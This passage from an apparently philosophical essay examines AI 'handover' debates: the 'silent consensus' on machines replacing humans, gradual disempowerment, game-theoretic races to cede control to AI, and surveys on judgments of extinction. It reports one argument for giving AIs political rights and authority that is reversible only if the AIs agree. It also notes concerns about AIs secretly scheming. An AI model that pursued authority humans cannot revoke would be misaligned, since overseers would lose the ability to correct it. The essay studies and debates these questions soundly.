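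Being able to reverse the decision therefore matters a great deal. An AI president who left office after losing an election would be compatible with self-government. An AI army would be riskier, because if it stopped being loyal to democracy, people might have no way to remove it. Alexander himself says relying on such an army would be more final than relying on human soldiers.

### The handover dispute of 2026

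Ball's lecture at Harvard on 22 October was mostly about whether humans can avoid handing over control. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said people in the industry accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He despises the consensus and wants people to use AI to extend their own abilities.

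In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from the lecture, Ball gives only his own views. He imagines a company whose AI systems can do research, negotiate contracts and make things without human labour. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have good reason to stop having people manage it. The same reasoning applies to other companies, so people could lose control of the economy even though no owner wanted that. He writes that what happens next is uncertain, and that people might do very well if the machines cared about them.

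Ball offers some evidence that believers in the consensus are too hasty. He thinks that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. But this is only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated everything. On that model, we would expect a healthy labour market in the early stages of disempowerment.

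The dispute grew in November, when the news site Axios published a report that CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* dates to the 25th. Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* says unnamed sources told Axios that some Anthropic employees think humans will and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had spoken publicly in favour of human control. Anthropic disputed the report's portrayal, and Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to give up their free will.

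Amodei distinguishes between AI that does tasks, such as designing a drug or writing software, and AI that governs people. CIOL reports that he sees benefits and risks in the first but wants political decisions to stay with democratic institutions. This distinction offers less protection than it seems to, because the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe starts with tasks. Governments may stop listening to people because companies no longer need them to work. Elections could continue throughout but have less and less effect.

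Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies that opponents of handover inside the AI companies have no good alternative. He cites two researchers, Jan Leike, who disavows the silent consensus, and Boaz Barak, who also wants humans to keep control. Barak hopes that well-behaved AIs can monitor the others and stay ahead of them. But he expects us to lose control on our current path, and his plan would require limiting the pace of progress, which he doesn't know how to do. The only better alternative to handover that Mowshowitz knows of is not building superintelligent AIs.

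Bentham's Bulldog had argued the opposite in June, in a guest post for the research organisation Forethought. On this view, humans would no longer make most of the important decisions in the best future, because AIs could be wiser, kinder and much faster. The AIs should also revise their moral beliefs when they meet better arguments, because every past society made terrible moral mistakes and ours is probably no exception.

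The post lists conditions that AIs should meet first. There should be strong evidence that they aren't secretly scheming, they should be good at philosophy and have consistent preferences, and they should have shown good judgment in smaller matters, such as running a company. They must also be willing to keep changing their values. This last condition guards against a permanent moral mistake, but it doesn't let humans take back control, because an AI could change its mind about nearly everything and still never agree to step down.

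One route the post favours is to give AIs political rights, after which they would eventually outnumber human voters. If a million AIs had the vote and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber eight billion people in 13 months. Anyone who could afford enough computers could then create a voting majority. Bentham's Bulldog argues that, in a world with vast numbers of digital minds, the only way to prevent handover is to disenfranchise them. That would seriously wrong any minds that mattered morally, but people could avoid that wrong by not creating so many of them.

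The post also argues that the possible benefits of handover outweigh any loss of human influence, since it might benefit billions of digital minds for each human who lost a vote. This argument is strong if those minds would exist anyway. But if they would exist only because of the handover, the argument depends on counting the happiness of extra lives as a gain, which equivalence theorists refuse to do.

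The positions in the dispute differ in what they imply about survival, consent and reversal.

| Position | Do humans survive? | Who consents? | Can people reverse it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True successionism, which Alexander rejects | Not necessarily | Perhaps nobody | No |
| Handover that serves human interests, which Alexander finds plausible | Yes | Voters, if they elect an AI | Yes, while elections still work |
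| The silent consensus, which Ball rejects | Perhaps, though not necessarily well | Owners and officials, one decision at a time | Less and less |
| Handover to AIs that revise their moral beliefs, which Bentham's Bulldog favours | Yes, perhaps with the solar system to themselves | Whoever gives the AIs political rights | Only if the AIs agree |
| Not building superintelligence, which Mowshowitz prefers | Yes, as far as this danger goes | Whoever agrees to the restriction | Yes, people could build it later |

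Of the parties to the dispute whose preferences are listed in the table, none wants humanity to end. The unchosen decline is most like the silent consensus, in which people agree to many small steps but never to the result.

### Ceding control because rivals do

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive much of this process. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that don't. Countries that rely on people for defence may fall behind countries that give more power to AI. Each decision to cede control may be voluntary, but the people who make these decisions may not be consenting to what follows.

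Suppose two states must each decide whether to keep human control of military and economic planning or hand it over to AI. The table shows how good each outcome would be for each state's people by their own standards, with higher numbers being better.

| | B keeps control | B cedes control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps control | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| A cedes control | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

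The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps control, A gets 4 by ceding and 3 by keeping control. If B cedes, A gets 2 by ceding and 1 by keeping control. A therefore does better by ceding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cede and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the outcome in which they both keep control and get 3 each.

Whether A is under duress depends partly on what the 1 stands for. A company that refuses to cede control may lose customers, which is an ordinary business risk, but a state that refuses may lose a war. If A cedes control only because B's AI-run army would otherwise invade, it decides about as freely as someone who hands their wallet to a robber.

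But even without a threat, neither people has consented to the world in which both states cede control. If they could sign an enforceable treaty under which both states keep control, they would, since each would get 3 instead of 2. They ceded control because they had no way to make such an agreement, not because they wanted AI to run things.

Competition doesn't always undermine consent. Suppose AI would govern so well that both states would get 3.5 if both ceded. Each would still cede whatever the other did, but now both would be happy with the result and would turn down the treaty. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases, so if every government and company hands control to AI, we can't tell from that alone whether anyone wanted it to happen.

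Restraint is easier if states can take control back. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and each keeps control for as long as the other does. A state that cedes first gains 1 point that year, but once its rival follows, it gets 2 points instead of 3 every year after that. Restraint is worthwhile as long as the state cares about the next few years nearly as much as this one. However, if ceding first gave a state a permanent lead worth 4 points a year, restraint would never be worthwhile. An irreversible handover therefore makes it harder for rivals to hold back, and also prevents people from changing their minds afterwards.

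A treaty could also impose a penalty on any state that cedes control. In the original example, a penalty worth more than 1 point would make it better to keep control whatever the other state did. But someone would have to notice the breach for the penalty to be applied. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a minister is making decisions or just approving every recommendation.

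With many companies, control can pass to AI even if most owners refuse to give it up. Suppose 100 companies are the same size, and ten of them let AI run the business and grow by 20% a year as a result, while the other 90 don't grow. After about 12 years the ten have half the market, and after 25 years they have more than 90%, even though no owner has changed her mind or given in to a threat.

To prevent this, a government would have to stop people from running their own businesses as they liked. Ball accepts that if autonomous companies begin to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". That may be too pessimistic. An owner required to keep human managers loses much less than Ana would if her neighbours stopped her from having a child, and voters can repeal the requirement if it turns out to be a mistake.

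## What people judge when asked

Philosophers on every side of these questions appeal to what most people would say. Derek Parfit, unusually, expected most people to disagree with him about his two nuclear wars. He predicted they would think the first 99% of deaths mattered more than the last 1%. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this prediction on about 2,500 people from the British and US public and the Oxford student body.

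### Parfit's comparison as an experiment

In the main British study, 1,251 people ranked three outcomes from best to worst:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- A catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Most people put them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. They counted anyone who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad". The researchers used 80% where Parfit had 99%, so that recovery would seem more plausible.

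Each participant saw one of five versions, including the plain one above. In another, the catastrophe kills zebras, and in a third it makes people sterile but kills nobody. A fourth adds a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover from losing 80% of people but not from losing everyone. In the last, humanity goes on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless everyone dies. The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and two of them with 196 Oxford students.

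The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

So Parfit was right about most people. But someone who doesn't find extinction uniquely bad in this sense need not hold the equivalence view. With eight billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and the larger one kills another 1.6 billion. A further-loss theorist might think that losing the future is as bad as four billion deaths. The additional loss from extinction would then be as bad as 5.6 billion deaths, which is still less bad than the 6.4 billion deaths in the smaller catastrophe. To find extinction uniquely bad, they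 would have to think that losing the future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Anyone who holds the total view and expects a long, happy future will think so, but many further-loss theorists may not.

The researchers also asked the second question only of people who had given the expected ranking. In the plain version, this excluded about one in six of the British participants and a third of the students. Some of them may have thought it would be better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in the ruins, and a few may have been pro-extinctionists.

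### When the catastrophe makes people sterile

Schubert and colleagues included the sterilisation version because they suspected that people were focusing on the victims. They expected more participants to notice the lost future if the catastrophe did less harm to the people alive. In Britain, the share who found extinction uniquely bad doubled, as expected. In the United States it rose by only ten points, and a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time if the change of wording made no difference. This effect is therefore less certain than those of the other changes, which were clear in both countries.

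An ordinary weighing of harms could produce the same pattern. Suppose being unable to have children is a tenth as bad as dying. The last step is then worse than the first if losing the future is worse than 480 million deaths. In the plain version, losing the future had to be worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who places that loss between the two figures would answer the two versions differently without having overlooked anything in either.

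Nobody is killed in the sterilisation version, but it still involves harms other than the lost future. Making people sterile against their will is a serious harm, and four times as many people suffer it in the first step as in the last. But only the last step leaves a generation to grow old with nobody younger to look after it, so an equivalence theorist could find that step especially bad.

Nobody agrees to anything in this version, so it is much closer to the secret infertility than to the agreed end. Each participant also saw only one version, so none of them compared a violent end with a gentle one. In a better test of whether the manner of the end matters, the same people would rank several ends, with suffering and consent varied separately and the same kind of world following each. Researchers could then change what follows, from an empty planet to one full of happy machines, and see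 whether the ranking changed.

### Painful and painless extinction

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, come closer to asking about how humanity ends. In one of their five studies, which they ran in 2024 with 251 Americans, participants judged painful extinction worse than painless extinction. On average, they still thought painless extinction was bad, but this doesn't show that they rejected the equivalence view, because a painless extinction can still cut eight billion lives short.

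The same participants answered a more general question about whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years. About 66% said bad, 7% said good and 27% said neither. The results were similar for 185 Americans in 2022 and 143 people in China in 2023. Finneron-Burns observes that many philosophers assume extinction would be bad or wrong and go straight to how to avoid it, but about a third of these participants didn't share that assumption.

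Most participants imagined a catastrophe that caused great suffering, so the 66% probably includes people who were reacting to that suffering. But the strongest reasons people gave Coleman and colleagues included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain of the people dying. At least the first two seem to be about more than how humanity ends.

There is also some evidence that people want humanity to last for reasons other than total happiness. In the poster abstract *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues describe a choice between a million people alive at a time for 300,000 years and a billion at a time for 300 years. Both come to 300 billion years of life, and the researchers kept happiness the same. On the total view, the two are equally good, but people preferred the smaller population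 that lasted longer. This fits the views of Scheffler and Frick, though the abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the strength of the preference.

The priority people give to preventing extinction depends on whether they compare it with other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked the 2022 group whether reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", 63% agreed. When the 2024 group ranked eight issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Different people answered the two questions, but the same person could plausibly give both answers, since it is easier to agree that one thing matters most when you don't see the alternatives.

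### Philosophers, and polls about AI

Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* advertised Torres's survey of about 50 questions for philosophers and philosophy students. Torres wanted to know how much the circumstances of our extinction matter, and whether it would make a difference if the extinction were entirely voluntary or a new human species replaced us. The post has no results because it was an invitation to take part.

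Comments on the survey show how hard these questions are to word. One statement was that a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good. A reader pointed out that this could mean better than nothing or better than a world with humans in it. Someone who loves whales might accept the first and reject the second. Another reader, a utilitarian, chose "neither agree nor disagree" for many of the questions, perhaps most, because they thought nobody knows enough about the future to answer them. If many philosophers did the same, their neutral answers would look like indifference to extinction but reflect uncertainty about the facts.

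Polls about AI have mostly asked about fear and regulation:

- Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a poll of 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025. It asked how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans". About 21% were extremely concerned, 20% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, while 25% were not concerned at all.
- Hildenbrand, in *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, describes a 2025 poll by Yahoo and YouGov about what people expect to happen.
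- Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, surveyed 3,500 Americans across 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI.
- Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found in June 2026 that 49.5% of respondents disagreed with the idea that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits.

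None of these questions is about whether it would be acceptable for AI to take humanity's place, and the answers are a poor guide to what people would say if asked that. Someone might want to ban sentient AI because it could replace us, or because it could suffer. "Dominating" might make one person think of slavery and another think of a few very powerful companies. People who expect AI to destroy humanity presumably don't welcome it, but that is still a guess. The polls do suggest that successionists would have to persuade many people before a handover could be called consensual.

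### Whether people neglect large numbers

Torres's point that we respond weakly to large numbers could also explain away some of these results. If people can't feel the difference between eight billion lives and 500 trillion, they will give the lost future far too little weight. The fact that most people don't find extinction uniquely bad would then be no evidence against Parfit.

The best evidence for this comes from another study by Coleman and colleagues. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for reducing the risk to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Some participants had first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of a million people, and their median answer for extinction was 9.5%. But a 9.5% chance of eight billion deaths means 760 million expected deaths, 760 times as many as the certain destruction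 of the city would cause. Someone who took the numbers seriously would presumably act on a much smaller risk.

Thinking about the city also made no significant difference to how participants would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and things like healthcare. In a further study with 568 Americans, a short course in multiplying the probability of a disaster by how bad it would be made no significant difference either. People may not respond to numbers even when someone shows them how, or they may think we should help people who are suffering now before we protect people who may never exist. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this last concern rigorously.

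The charge of neglecting numbers is weaker in Parfit's comparison. A person who counts only victims will compare 6.4 billion deaths with 1.6 billion and correctly conclude that the first step is worse. A person who is numb to numbers may give the same answer because both catastrophes feel like the end of the world. Researchers could tell the two apart by having the smaller catastrophe kill only 20%. The last step would then kill 6.4 billion people, so anyone counting victims would call it worse, but someone numb to numbers might not change their answer.

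People may also ignore the 500 trillion because they don't think extra happy lives make the world much better. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4. Someone who thinks each new life adds nothing can conclude, without any error in arithmetic, that 500 trillion of them add nothing.

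The reminder version is better evidence that people overlook the future. It raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 27 points in Britain and 21 in the United States, without changing any facts about the catastrophes. Schubert (2019), in a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, concludes that people's views "may be relatively unstable", partly because most of them haven't thought much about the subject. However, a reminder in bold type also shows participants what the researchers consider important. None of the five versions reminded people to think about the victims, and such a reminder might have moved the answers the other way.

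By contrast, the answers in the very-good-future version don't show that people's judgments are unstable, since it is reasonable to think that losing the better future it describes would be worse. That version also says that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the plain version doesn't mention, so we can't tell how much of the change in answers came from the thought of future happiness.

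Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might agree with Parfit more if they reflected more. Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but this may be because people who enjoy careful calculation are drawn to moral theories that require it. Among people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 24 of the 28 who answered the plain version found extinction uniquely bad. But they may have chosen that cause because they already held this view, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

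Concern for victims is also not a mistake that people should correct on reflection. Participants were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, probably because they cared less about each zebra. They may have been partial towards humans, but it would be strange to conclude that people would judge human extinction more accurately if they cared less about its victims.

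If people do neglect large numbers, they also underestimate how bad the abusive ending would be, since nobody can imagine eight billion slaves. Correcting the mistake would make both the abuse and the lost future seem worse. The lost future would worsen by far more, but only for someone who already thinks people who never exist should count.
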